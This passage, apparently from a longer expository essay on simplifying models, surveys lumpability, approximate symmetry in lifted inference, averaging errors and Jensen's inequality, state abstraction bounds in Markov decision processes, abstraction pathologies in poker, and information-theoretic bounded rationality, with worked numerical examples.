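Banisch and Lima study a simple model of opinion in which each person holds one of two views, and at each step a random person copies the view of a random contact. If everyone is equally likely to copy everyone else, the number of people holding each view is enough to predict what happens. Removing a single link can make those numbers insufficient. Suppose that in a group of three, persons 2 and 3 never meet, and two of the three already agree. If person 1 disagrees, they can copy either of the others. If person 2 disagrees, they can copy only person 1, so full agreement at the next step is half as likely. Tracking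 person 1's view separately and counting the views of the other two restores lumpability, with six states instead of the original eight.

A model that splits a population into a few groups can still be small. Banisch and Lima consider two villages of 50 people each, where everyone holds one of two views. They count only how many people in each village hold the first view, which gives 51 × 51 = 2,601 states instead of 2^100, or about 10^30. Keeping separate counts matters when links between the villages are a hundred times weaker than links within them. Suppose 50 of the 100 people hold each view. Reaching agreement takes 9,437 steps on average if both villages are evenly divided, and 11,921 if each village is unanimous but they disagree with each other. A model with a single count for the whole population would treat these cases as the same. If everyone mixed equally, the average would be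 6,880 steps.

Grouping saves much less computation when people sit at a round table and copy only their neighbours. Every seat is in the same position as every other, but one count is not enough, because two friends who agree behave differently when they sit side by side and when they sit apart. The model stays the same if everyone moves round by one place, but not if any two people swap. Merging arrangements that differ only by a rotation reduces the number of states from 2^N to about 2^N/N. For 20 people, that leaves 52,488 states.

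### Things that are nearly interchangeable

Probabilities estimated from data hardly ever match exactly, even for things that really are alike, so a method that requires exact equality may find nothing to group. Milch and colleagues suggested in 2008 that a program could ignore slight differences to save time. *Lifted Model Construction under Approximate Commutativity* (Luttermann, Speller and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this and how much error it can cause.

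Their models consist of tables of weights like those for the three chairs. One example relates a company's revenue to the competence of two employees, Alice and Bob. If it doesn't matter who is who, the weight for "Alice high, Bob low" equals the weight for "Alice low, Bob high" at each level of revenue, and the table needs only the number of highly competent employees. Luttermann and colleagues relax this. Two weights a and b count as equal within ε if

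(1 − ε)b ≤ a ≤ (1 + ε)b and (1 − ε)a ≤ b ≤ (1 + ε)a.

In other words, the larger weight is at most 1 + ε times the smaller. A group is interchangeable within ε if reshuffling values among its members never changes a weight by more than a factor of 1 + ε. The method replaces the nearly equal weights with a single number, such as their average. For example, with ε = 0.1, it could replace 1 and 1.1 with 1.05.

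It would be convenient to look for such groups by comparing two members at a time. Luttermann and colleagues prove that this doesn't work, using a table for three variables that can each be high, medium or low. The important entries are the six in which each level occurs once:

| First | Second | Third | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | medium | low | 1 |
| high | low | medium | 1.1 |
| medium | high | low | 1.1 |
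| low | medium | high | 1.1 |
| medium | low | high | 1.21 |
| low | high | medium | 1.21 |

All other combinations have weight 1. Swapping any two values in any row of the table changes the weight by a factor of 1.1, up or down, so each pair of variables is interchangeable within ε = 0.1. In the first row, swapping the first two values gives medium, high, low, with a weight of 1.1. Swapping the first and third values of that result gives low, high, medium, with a weight of 1.21. Together, the two swaps change the weight by 21%, more than ε allows, so the three variables are not interchangeable as a group.

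When things are exactly interchangeable, swapping them any number of times changes nothing, so an exact method can find small groups and merge those that overlap. An approximate method also has to check the merged group, because the small changes from each swap can add up to a much larger one in a bigger group. For example, suppose each free chair in the front half of the lecture room multiplies the weight of an arrangement by 1.1. Swapping two chairs never changes the weight by more than 10%, but an arrangement with all ten front chairs free and the back full has 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the weight of one with the front full and all ten back chairs free.

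Once a group has passed the check, the error has a limit. Luttermann and colleagues compare the new model with the old one by taking the ratio of their probabilities for every possible arrangement, and then subtracting the logarithm of the smallest ratio from the logarithm of the largest. If the method has changed k tables, this distance is at most

2k ln(1 + ε).

Each table can raise the weight of one arrangement by a factor of 1 + ε and lower the weight of another by the same factor, so k tables can change the odds of any answer by a factor of at most (1 + ε)^(2k). For one table and ε = 0.001, the odds change by at most about 0.2%. For seven tables and ε = 0.1, they can change by a factor of up to 3.8, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 79%.

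Taking the plain average gives a tighter limit, which Luttermann and colleagues prove can't be improved in general. How much tighter it is depends on how many weights share an average. In the table for Alice and Bob, at most two do, and with ε = 0.1 the largest possible change in the odds falls from a factor of 1.21 to 1.1. In a table covering 20 chairs, a single average can replace the weights of more than 100,000 arrangements, and the limit stays very close to 1.21.

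Luttermann and colleagues tested the approximate method on artificial models with exact symmetries, which they broke slightly by multiplying the weights in one, three or seven tables by random numbers between 1 and 1 + ε, with ε at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The exact method could no longer compress those tables, and its running time rose steeply as the models grew, while the approximate method's stayed almost constant. On the largest models, the approximate method answered queries more than 30 times as fast as the exact method, and it took no longer to compress the models beforehand.

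Apart from a few outliers, the two methods gave nearly the same probabilities in every setting, and the errors stayed well within the limit even with seven altered tables and ε = 0.1. But this was a favourable test, because the underlying things were identical apart from random noise, much of which cancels out in an average. If the front chairs in a lecture room really are a little more popular than the back ones, averaging removes a real difference. The proven limit still applies, but the experiments provide little evidence of how close the errors would come to it.

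## Errors from treating unlike things as alike

Treating every member of a group as average does little harm when the members are nearly identical. When they differ a lot, the harm depends on the query. Suppose a desk holds nine books weighing 0.2 kg each and a monitor weighing 3.2 kg. A coarse model could describe them as ten objects with an average weight of 0.5 kg and a total weight of 5 kg.

For some queries this summary is as good as the full list. Multiplying 0.5 kg by ten gives the exact total weight, which is enough to calculate anything proportional to it, such as postage at a fixed price per kilogram. But if the question is whether a robot arm that holds 2 kg can lift each object, a reasoner who treats every object as average will say yes, and the arm will fail to lift the 3.2 kg monitor. The average also gives the wrong total if the effort of moving an object equals its weight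 squared. Ten average objects would take 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 units of effort, while the real ones take 9 × 0.2² + 3.2² = 10.6, more than four times as much, nearly all of it for the monitor.

The summary is true, but it is a mistake to assume that each object weighs about as much as the average one. Without that assumption, a reasoner can still give a partial answer about the arm. If ten objects weigh 5 kg together, at most two of them can weigh more than 2 kg, so the arm can lift at least eight.

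### Jensen's inequality

The size of the error in the effort depends on how spread out the weights are. The usual measure is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Each book is 0.3 kg below the mean and the monitor is 2.7 kg above it, so the variance is (9 × 0.3² + 2.7²)/10 = 0.81. The coarse model's error is 10.6 − 2.5 = 8.1, which is the number of objects times the variance. This holds for any n objects with weights w and mean m:

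Σ w² = n m² + n Var(w).

A reasoner who adds the variance to the summary can therefore work out the effort exactly. The variance can also show that some object is too heavy for the arm. If ten objects average 0.5 kg and none weighs more than 2 kg, their variance can't exceed 0.75. A variance of 0.81 shows that at least one weighs more than 2 kg, though not which one.

The general rule is *Jensen's inequality*. If f is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upward as the graph of w² does, then

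average of f(w) ≥ f(average of w).

If the graph curves downward, the inequality reverses. The two sides are equal if the graph is a straight line or if all members are the same. For other smooth functions, the gap is roughly half the second derivative of f times the variance, as long as the members don't differ too much.

These errors add up over many groups rather than cancelling out. If a removal firm uses average weights to estimate the effort of moving each desk in a building, it will underestimate the effort for every desk that holds unequal objects, so the total error grows with each such desk.

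Biologists call this mistake the fallacy of the average. *Performance in a variable world* gives the example of an organism that spends its nights at 21°C and its days at 31°C. The average temperature is 26°C, but the organism does worse on average than it would at a constant 26°C, because the graph of its performance against temperature curves downward. A study of barnacles, *The role of intraspecific trait variation in driving post‐metamorphic survival*, uses the variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of body sizes to estimate the error in a survival forecast based on average size.

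Epidemiologists face the same problem when they know only the average exposure and average risk in each group. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that if each person's risk rises in a straight line with exposure, the group averages fall on that line. If the relationship is curved, the averages generally don't fall on the curve, even when there is no other source of bias.

Jensen's inequality doesn't cover whether the arm can lift an object, because the answer jumps at a threshold instead of curving one way. The error can go in either direction. If the arm can hold 2 kg, all ten objects would seem liftable judging by their average weight, but only nine are. If it can hold only 0.4 kg, none would seem liftable, though nine still are.

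### Planning many steps ahead

When someone plans several steps ahead, an error about one situation also affects the estimates for every situation that leads to it. Computer scientists usually study this with a *Markov decision process*, which is a Markov chain with a choice of actions and payoffs. A payoff t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later payoffs count for less. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted total payoff from taking that action and then following the best plan. The best plan always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

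A coarse model of such a problem merges states into groups and averages the payoffs and chances within each group. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five kinds of grouping by what states must have in common before a planner may merge them. From strictest to loosest, the requirements are:

- the same payoff and the same chance of moving into each group, for every action
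- the same value for every action, whatever plan the planner follows afterwards
- the same Q-value for every action
- the same best action, with the same Q-value
- the same best action

States that meet one requirement also meet all the looser ones. The strictest requirement is lumpability, extended to include actions and payoffs. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that under any of the first four requirements, the best plan for the coarse model is also best in the detailed one. Merging states only because they share a best action doesn't guarantee this.

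Suppose a visitor is in a corridor between two lecture halls. A seat in the far hall is worth 10, a seat in the near hall is worth 4, and walking to the far hall subtracts 1. The best action inside either hall is to sit down, so a planner might merge the two into one category, "in a hall", where sitting is worth 7 on average. The extra walk now seems to gain nothing, so the planner sends the visitor to the near hall, for a reward of 4 instead of 9. The planner can still represent the better plan, "walk to the far hall, then sit down", in the coarse model, but solving the model doesn't produce it. The fourth requirement would have prevented the merger, because sitting down has different values in the two halls.

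Walsh and colleagues describe a test problem in which an agent moves around a grid while also keeping track of a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. The agent can change either one, but doing so brings a penalty and no benefit. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, so a grouping that preserves every Q-value must keep the colour but can drop the counter, leaving d states per position instead of d². A grouping that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both. A grouping that preserves only the best action can also drop one of the two position coordinates, but planning with the remaining coordinate gives a worse plan.

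Researchers are still looking for other conditions under which abstraction preserves the best plan. For example, *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition based on a linear relationship between the values in the original and abstract models.

### How much a plan can lose

A planner usually has to solve the detailed problem to check whether two states have the same Q-values, and may then find no states to merge. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) generated random problems with 100 states and found no two with the same Q-values.

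They therefore allowed a planner to merge states whose Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then from any starting state,

value of the best plan − value of the coarse model's plan ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

If γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the largest possible value of any plan is 1/(1 − γ) = 20, and the bound on the loss is 0.02/0.0025 = 8. Treating states that differ by only 0.01 as alike could therefore reduce a plan's value by up to 40% of the largest possible value.

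The proof shows how such a small difference can grow:

1. Averaging within a group can shift an action's value by 0.01. The planner bases that value on later states, whose values may be off as well. The errors add up to at most 0.01 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.01/(1 − γ) = 0.2.
2. The planner may undervalue the best action by 0.2 and overvalue another by 0.2, so a single choice can lose up to 0.4.
3. The planner may make such a choice at every step. The discounted losses add up to at most 0.4/(1 − γ) = 8.

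The bound becomes useless once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, because it is then at least as large as the largest possible value. This threshold is 0.025 for γ = 0.95 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99, so someone who cares more about the distant future needs much more closely matched groups to get any guarantee.

The bound also assumes that the planner solves the coarse model exactly and that every pair of states in a group meets the condition on ε. It holds regardless of how much weight each state gets in the average. The difficult part in practice is knowing ε, since the Q-values come from the detailed problem.

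A planner can avoid this by comparing immediate payoffs and the chances of moving into each group, which don't require a solution. The guarantee is then weaker. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that other researchers found a mistake in the original proof for this case and also tightened the result. With k groups, and with payoffs and chances that differ by at most ε, the loss is now at most

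2ε(1 + γ(k − 1))/(1 − γ)².

For ten groups, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 7.6. It would be 0.8 if the Q-values themselves were within 0.001 of each other.

Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound allows. Abel and colleagues tested their Q-value grouping on several small problems with γ = 0.95. In one, a taxi has to collect passengers and take them to their destinations. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, the bound allows a loss of 16 to 20 out of a possible 20, but the grouped model had fewer states and its plan lost nothing. Beyond 0.025, the plan's value fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the taxi receiving no reward unless it completes the task, so losing one essential distinction can leave it with nothing. In random problems, where many plans are nearly as good as the best, the loss grew gradually. These experiments show how good a plan from grouped states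 can be, but not that grouping saved computation, because the researchers solved each detailed problem before forming the groups.

Part of the loss comes from how the planner uses the groups. In *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, Russo (2020) compared methods that must treat all states in a group alike. Some calculate a value for each group and use those values to choose actions, and their loss per period can grow in proportion to ε/(1 − γ). A *policy gradient* method instead adjusts the plan in small steps that raise its actual payoff, and Russo proved that its loss per period settles at no more than ε. The factor 1/(1 − γ) can be large; it is 20 when γ = 0.95.

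The two lecture halls show why this helps. A planner who relies on the merged value of 7 never discovers that the far hall is better, but one who tries both routes and compares the results will learn to take the longer walk, even while using the single category "in a hall". *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) gives a similar guarantee for a method that learns values from experience. The method's eventual loss per period is proportional to ε, however long the task lasts.

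### When more detail makes things worse

Splitting a group never increases the error in the effort of clearing the desk, because it never increases the total squared distance from the group averages. How much the error falls depends on which objects are separated. Putting the monitor in its own group removes the whole error of 8.1, while separating five of the books from the other five objects only reduces it to 7.2.

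However, splitting a group can make the answer worse when the query has a threshold. If the arm can lift at most 1 kg, the single group gives a count of ten liftable objects, one too many. If the monitor and two books form one group and the other seven books form another, the first group averages 1.2 kg, so the finer model gives a count of only seven, two too few.

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues found a more serious version of this in poker (*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, 2009). Full-size poker was too large to solve, so programmers grouped similar hands, solved the smaller game and used the resulting strategy in the full one. They expected finer groups to give stronger strategies.

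Waugh and colleagues checked this in Leduc hold'em, a game with only six cards: two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card and bets, then the dealer turns up a shared card and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared one wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The game is small enough that they could calculate a strategy's *exploitability* exactly. This is how much more the strategy loses per hand than a perfect strategy would, against an opponent who knows it and plays the best response to it. It is measured in thousandths of a small bet.

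In the table, every model except the full one also reduces the shared card to whether it matches the player's own.

| Private cards that the player's model tells apart | Exploitability if the model groups the opponent's cards in the same way | Exploitability if the model leaves the opponent's cards ungrouped |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 0 |
| Jack, queen and king | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| King and "jack or queen" | 272.2 | 69.0 |
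| Jack and "queen or king" | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| None | 755.8 | 219.3 |

When the model grouped both players' cards, a strategy that treated jacks and queens as the same card was less exploitable than one that told them apart. A simplified game can have several solutions, but an unlucky choice among them doesn't explain this result, because even the finer model's best solution had an exploitability of 357.7.

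Allowing more bet sizes in the model can also make the resulting strategy more exploitable. In a version of the game where players choose how much to bet, Waugh and colleagues first allowed both players in the model only one bet, all their chips. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 238.0. Adding a bet equal to the pot raised exploitability to 373.3, but allowing four bet sizes lowered it to 94.0.

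A finer model can also win or lose because of how much data there is to fit it, but here the programs knew the rules exactly. The trouble came from the opponent in the model, who couldn't do everything that a real opponent could. Waugh and colleagues explain this with a small game in which one player chooses A or B, the opponent chooses a, b, c or d at the same time, and the opponent pays the amount shown:

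| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the model contains only B for the player and c for the opponent. The player chooses B, which earns at least 5 whatever the real opponent does. If the player adds A to the model, A looks better because it earns 8 against c. But a real opponent can answer A with d, which leaves the player with nothing. Adding A lets the player exploit a weakness that only the model's opponent has, the inability to play d.

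Adding detail about the opponent can also lead to a worse strategy. If the model contains both of the player's options but only a and b for the opponent, any strategy that plays B at least 5/8 of the time is a solution and earns at least 3.75 on average in the real game. Adding c leaves a single solution, which plays B only 6/11 of the time and can average as little as 3.27. This happens because c makes B look riskier, while the model still lacks d, the option that makes A dangerous.

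Waugh and colleagues prove that a finer model of a player's own side never lowers the result the player can guarantee, provided the model leaves the opponent's side in full detail. Solving such a model finds the strategy with the best guaranteed result against everything the opponent can really do, and refining the player's side only adds strategies to choose from. In the small game, a player who can only choose B is sure of 5. Adding A raises the guarantee to 5⅓, which the player gets by playing B 8/9 of the time.

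The right-hand column of the poker table follows this order, and its numbers are also much lower. A player who couldn't see their own private card until the shared card appeared, but whose model included everything the opponent could do, had an exploitability of 219.3. That was lower than the exploitability of any strategy Waugh and colleagues reported for models that grouped the opponent's cards.

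Keeping the opponent's side in full usually takes too much computation in a large game. In 2009, the best programs could solve games with about 10^12 states, while the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em had about 10^18. Programmers therefore used groupings for both players. The program that solved the largest simplified game generally won the annual computer poker competition, which suggests that more detail often helped in practice. Waugh and colleagues still expected the problem to be common in full-size poker, because they hadn't designed the six-card game or its groupings to produce it.

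## The trade-off between accuracy and the cost of detail

To decide how detailed a model should be, a bounded reasoner has to weigh the value of more accurate answers against the extra computation they require.

*Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Lindig-León et al., 2019) introduces this trade-off with a guessing game, before testing people on a similar task with ellipses. The player sees a photograph of one of 12 animals, all equally likely. The animals are two kinds each of cat, dog, snake, lizard, frog and salamander. These six categories form three super-categories: mammals, reptiles and amphibians. Naming the exact animal ("Rottweiler") pays $1, naming its category ("dog") pays $0.80, and naming its super-category ("mammal") pays $0.60. A wrong answer pays nothing.

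Telling all 12 animals apart takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and a player who can do that should always name the animal. A player with only 2.6 bits can tell the six categories apart but not the two animals within each. Naming the category then earns $0.80 every time, while guessing between the two animals earns $0.50 on average. With 1.6 bits, the player can tell only the three super-categories apart. Naming the super-category then earns $0.60, while guessing the category averages $0.40 and guessing the animal averages $0.25. A player with no information does best by saying "mammal" every time, which averages $0.20.

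### Putting a price on information

Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, combine payoff and effort in one quantity for the reasoner to maximise:

E[U(w,a)] − (1/β) I(W;A).

Here w is the state of the world, such as the animal in the photograph, and a is the reasoner's action, such as the answer. U(w,a) is the payoff from action a in state w, and E means the average over all states and actions. I(W;A) is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits that the action reveals about the state. Each bit carries a penalty of 1/β, so β bits offset one unit of payoff. The reasoner controls p(a|w), the probability of taking each action in each state.

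The cost term favours abstraction because it is smaller when the answer reveals less about which animal is in the photograph. Saying "mammal" for four different animals therefore gives a smaller cost term than saying "Rottweiler" only for Rottweilers, which identifies the animal.

As β grows towards infinity, the penalty for each bit of information falls to zero, and the reasoner takes the best action in every state. The penalty grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero, so the reasoner takes the same action in every state, choosing the one with the highest average utility.

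This mathematics comes from *rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed to study how far someone can compress a message if they accept a given amount of error. Genewein and colleagues replace the error with lost payoff. Economists use a closely related approach called *rational inattention*. With information in bits, the best rule has the form

p(a|w) = p(a) 2^(βU(w,a)) / Z(w),

where p(a) is how often the reasoner takes action a overall, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer can find the solution by guessing p(a), calculating p(a|w) from it, averaging the result over all states to get a new p(a), and repeating. (The price 1/β doesn't cover the computation spent on this search for the best rule.)

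Suppose a bit costs $0.16, so β is about 6.2, and the player names exact animals, using all 12 names equally often. For any photograph, the right name has a weight of 2^6.2, or about 74, and each of the 11 wrong names has a weight of 1. The player is right 74 times in 85, or 87% of the time, and so earns $0.87 on average. This takes about 2.6 bits, the same amount with which the player earned only $0.80 before.

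The two results differ because the first calculation limits the player to six labels, while the second limits only the average information in the answers to 2.6 bits. Sorting every photograph under one of six labels earns at most $0.80 on average. In the second calculation, the player's recognition can be noisy in any way that meets the limit. Removing the last few errors takes a lot of information, so this player does better by attempting the exact name and sometimes getting it wrong. With 1.6 bits, the same freedom raises the best average from $0.60 to $0.68. The simple sums are right for a fixed number of labels, but they understate what the same number of bits can achieve without that restriction.

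Varying β traces out an *efficiency frontier*, the highest average payoff possible for each amount of information. Anyone below the frontier could get a higher average payoff with the same amount of information, or the same payoff with less.

A reasoner can fix an acceptable loss and look for the fewest bits that achieve it, or fix the number of bits and look for the smallest loss. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) uses both versions to decide how much of an unfamiliar environment a learner should try to learn. In its example, the environment consists of many smaller problems running side by side, and the nth problem can give a reward of at most 1/n. If there are 1,000 problems, the first 100 account for 69% of the largest possible total reward. With a standard learning method, the learner would keep studying all 1,000, whereas with the paper's method it aims for a simplified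 model, which it chooses again as it gathers data.

### Why groupings appear in sudden steps

One might expect the player's answers to become gradually more specific as information gets cheaper. In fact the best kind of answer changes abruptly. For answers that pay u and come from a set of N, Lindig-León and colleagues derive the best payoff after subtracting the cost of information. In bits, it is

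(1/β) log₂[(2^(βu) + N − 1)/N].

The player should use whichever of the three levels has the highest value. All three values change smoothly with the price of a bit, but the highest one changes at two particular prices, $0.227 and $0.211:

| Price of a bit | Best kind of answer | Chance of being right | Average payoff before costs | Bits used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above $0.227 | Super-category | 76% | $0.45 | 0.54 |
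| Just below $0.227 | Category | 70% | $0.56 | 0.99 |
| Just above $0.211 | Category | 73% | $0.59 | 1.13 |
| Just below $0.211 | Animal | 71% | $0.71 | 1.70 |

When the price falls just below $0.227, the player switches from "mammal" to "dog" and uses almost twice as much information. Between the two prices, the player keeps naming categories and gets them right more often as the price falls. The category is the best answer only over a narrow range of prices, because each finer level doubles the number of possible answers and adds the same $0.20 to the payoff.

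Genewein and colleagues found similar jumps in a simulated shop, where a program recommends an item based on what a customer has bought. There are 13 possible purchases. Each has one ideal follow-up, such as cream for strawberries or a sleeve for a laptop, which is worth 3 units of utility after that purchase and nothing after any other. Recommending the best-selling item in the purchase's category, such as fruit or computers, is worth 2.2, and recommending the best-seller in its super-category, food or electronics, is worth 1.6.

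If all 13 purchases are equally likely, a program that ignores them and always recommends the best-selling food earns an average payoff of 0.86. Telling food from electronics takes about one bit and raises the average to 1.6. Telling the four categories apart takes about two bits and raises it to 2.2. Identifying the exact purchase takes 3.7 bits and raises it to 3. The first bit adds about 0.74, the second adds about 0.6, and each further bit adds less than 0.5.

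As the penalty for using information fell, the program mostly moved through these levels in steps. Between steps, it kept the same set of recommendations but chose among them less randomly. It could also mix levels. At one intermediate penalty, it recommended category best-sellers after most purchases but specific items after three.

### Grouping by payoff

The program groups strawberries with limes because the same recommendation earns 2.2 after either. It has no information about whether the two fruits are alike, so the same reason would apply to grouping strawberries with a coffee machine if one recommendation worked equally well after both.

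Genewein and colleagues show the difference between payoff and resemblance more clearly with a simulated animal that judges other animals by size. Insects have sizes 2, 3 and 4, rodents 6, 7 and 8, and large cats 10, 11 and 12. The animal can hunt the insects and rodents but has to flee from the cats. When choosing between actions takes a lot of computation, the animal does best to perceive the others only as prey or predators. Sizes 2 and 8 then fall into the same category, although they differ by six units, while 8 and 10 fall into different ones.

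When information is cheap, it pays to tell the individual insects apart, because each calls for its own hunting pattern. The cats still form a single category because the animal should run from all of them. Genewein and colleagues compared this with an animal that perceives size directly, with some random error. Both kinds of perception carried about two bits, but the one that followed payoffs earned more. (Their method has no guarantee of finding the best solution when perception and action each have a price, so an even better grouping may exist.)

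The best grouping also depends on how common each case is. In another of their examples, an automated system gives patients one of three first diagnoses before a specialist sees them. There are three diseases, one of the heart and two of the lungs, and each has two types. If all six types are equally common, the best three diagnoses are the three diseases. If heart disease becomes more common, the system does better with one diagnosis for each type of heart disease and a single diagnosis for both lung diseases. The symptoms and treatments haven't changed, but telling the two types of heart disease apart is now useful more often.

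Resemblance still matters indirectly, because things that look alike often call for the same response. Grouping by appearance therefore often produces the same groups as grouping by payoff. It fails with the large cats, where someone who goes by size alone will spend effort distinguishing a 10 from a 12 and may confuse an 8 with a 10.

### The cost of running the model

I(W;A) measures how closely the action depends on the state of the world, but not the computation needed to get from one to the other. An usher who wants to know how many chairs will be free at nine o'clock may have to work through the evening minute by minute, but Genewein and colleagues' formula would count only the information in the final answer.

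Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, include this work. Their framework, *state space compression*, is for someone who wants to predict some quantity in a system that changes over time. The modeller chooses a way to turn the detailed state into a coarse one, a rule for moving the coarse state forward in time, and a way to read the prediction off the result. The aim is to minimise

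κC + αE,

where E is the average error of the predictions, C is the cost of computation, and κ and α are weights that express how much each matters. The modeller can also give more weight to errors at some times than at others. C has two parts. One is the cost of running the coarse model and reading off its predictions. The other is the cost of the first mapping, which turns the detailed state into the coarse one and may involve physical measurement as well as calculation.

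One of Wolpert and colleagues' examples is a flock of birds. A detailed model has six numbers per bird, three for its position and three for its velocity, so 1,000 birds require 6,000 numbers. If someone wants to predict only the centre of the flock, 15 numbers might be enough: three for the centre's position, three for the flock's total momentum, and nine for its rough shape. Whether they are enough depends on how the birds steer. Someone also has to observe the flock to get the starting values of these 15 numbers, and for a single short forecast this may take more effort than running the model.

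Including the prediction error rules out the trivial solution of merging every state into one group. That model is lumpable, because the system stays in the group with certainty, and it takes no computation to run. Wolpert and colleagues point out that it would count as a valid simplification under some earlier definitions. In their framework it scores badly unless the system is pure noise, in which case a single group is the right choice because a detailed model predicts no better.

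The framework also shows why the size of a coarse model can be a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Moving a model forward one step takes 100 multiplications if it has ten variables that each depend on all ten, but only 36 if it has 12 variables that each depend on three. If the extra variables also make the larger model more accurate, choosing between the two involves no trade-off. According to Wolpert and colleagues, most earlier work on simplifying models either ignored the computation needed to run them or used the number of variables as a stand-in for it.

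### Do bits measure effort?

Wolpert and colleagues discuss several ways to measure computation but don't recommend one. They consider running time, the length of the shortest program that does the job, and several measures based on information, which they hope will be easier to optimise. Genewein and colleagues measure computation in bits, and their results about the best level of detail depend on bits being a reasonable measure of effort.

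One argument for bits comes from searching by trial and error. Suppose the player in the guessing game thinks of answers at random, checks each against the photograph, and stops at the first that fits. On average this takes three tries for a super-category, six for a category and 12 for an animal. Genewein and colleagues show that for this kind of search, the average number of tries is at least 2 to the power of the number of bits, so more bits mean more work.

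But each extra bit doubles the number of tries, so the best level of detail can depend on whether the player pays per bit or per try. If the player pays per bit, the category is best only when a bit costs between $0.211 and $0.227, a range of about 8%. If the player pays per try and keeps going until the answer is right, the category is best when a try costs between $0.033 and $0.067. The top of that range is twice the bottom, so the category is the best choice much more often.

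A more basic problem is that bits describe the relation between a question and its answer, and don't measure how hard the answer is to work out. "Is 8,051 odd?" and "Is 8,051 prime?" each have an answer worth at most one bit, but the second takes most people far longer. (It isn't, because it equals 83 × 97.) Genewein and colleagues accept that mutual information is only a lower bound on the actual effort. They suggest counting more effort per bit for a less efficient reasoner, and admit that this rate can be hard to determine in practice. A single rate also can't be right for both questions about 8,051.

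Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, propose a different limit, on how many facts someone can hold in mind and combine at once. In their main example, an investor, Mr Green, has to decide whether to take a $400,000 capital gain this year or next. He knows his income in both years, the tax rates and the rules. It follows with certainty from what he already knows that selling next year would save him $5,000, but he may still choose wrongly because the conclusion depends on 11 facts.

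If someone can combine L facts at a time and a conclusion rests on s facts, the fewest steps needed to reach it are

(s − 1)/(L − 1), rounded up, with a minimum of one.

Each step replaces up to L facts with one new fact, reducing the total by up to L − 1. Mr Green could see the answer in one step if he could hold all 11 facts in mind at once. He would need three steps with room for five facts, and ten with room for two. Time and mental space are therefore separate resources, and he can use less of one by using more of the other.

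Akerlof and colleagues also compare two rules that a lender might use. A loan application has four checks, each of which reads pass or fail. Under the first rule, the lender approves the loan only if all four pass. Under the second, the lender approves it whenever the first check passes, because that check shows that the government guarantees the loan. If each check is equally likely to pass or fail, independently of the others, the measures of effort disagree:

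| Measure of effort | All four checks must pass | Only the first check matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that the decision reveals about the application | 0.34 | 1 |
| Number of checks that can affect the decision | 4 | 1 |
| Checks read on average, stopping once the answer is certain | 1.9 | 1 |
| Steps to approve a good application, combining two facts at a time | 3 | 1 |

Measured in bits, the first rule takes about a third as much effort as the second, but on every other measure it takes more. The number of bits is low because only one application in 16 passes all four checks, so a lender who refuses everyone without reading anything makes the right decision 94% of the time. But getting every decision right requires reading the applications, and 0.34 bits greatly understates that work.

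Counting steps has a similar weakness. Akerlof and colleagues let the reasoner draw any conclusion from the facts in mind in one step, however hard that conclusion is to reach. "8,051 is not prime" follows from the number alone, so it counts as a one-step problem. Their formula also assumes that the reasoner has every intermediate concept they might need and always thinks of the most useful combination of facts next, so it gives a minimum, as the number of bits does.

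Evidence about memory doesn't clearly favour either measure. Akerlof and colleagues cite an experiment by Chase and Simon in which chess players saw a board for five seconds and then tried to reconstruct it. Experts placed about 16 of 20 pieces correctly when the positions came from real games, while novices placed about four. Both groups placed only about three when the positions were random. Akerlof and colleagues explain that an expert can hold a familiar arrangement of pieces as a single item. Someone who prefers bits could reply that a familiar arrangement is also more predictable to an expert, so it carries fewer bits.

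There is more direct evidence that the number of things matters. According to Akerlof and colleagues, the economist Ryan Oprea measured how burdensome people find it to follow various rules, and found that the burden rises with the number of elements they must track at once. This fits the idea that people use categories to reduce the number of items in mind. It doesn't show that the burden rises in proportion to that number, or rule out that bits and time also matter.

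Under any of these measures, a heavier penalty on using a resource never gives a reasoner a reason to use more of it. But a heavier penalty doesn't always favour a coarser model. If the penalty on running time rises, a modeller may have to switch from the model with ten variables to the faster one with 12.

### When one summary has to serve several tasks

An usher who can remember only one yes-or-no fact about the lecture room can remember whether at least four chairs are free or whether chair 1 is free, but not both. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) study when such conflicts arise.

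The simplest example is a corridor with two rewards. If both are to the right, an agent can collect them by always moving right, which requires no information about where it is. If there is one on each side, the agent has to change direction at some point, and deciding when takes one bit of information. With less than one bit, it has to choose a direction and give up the other reward.

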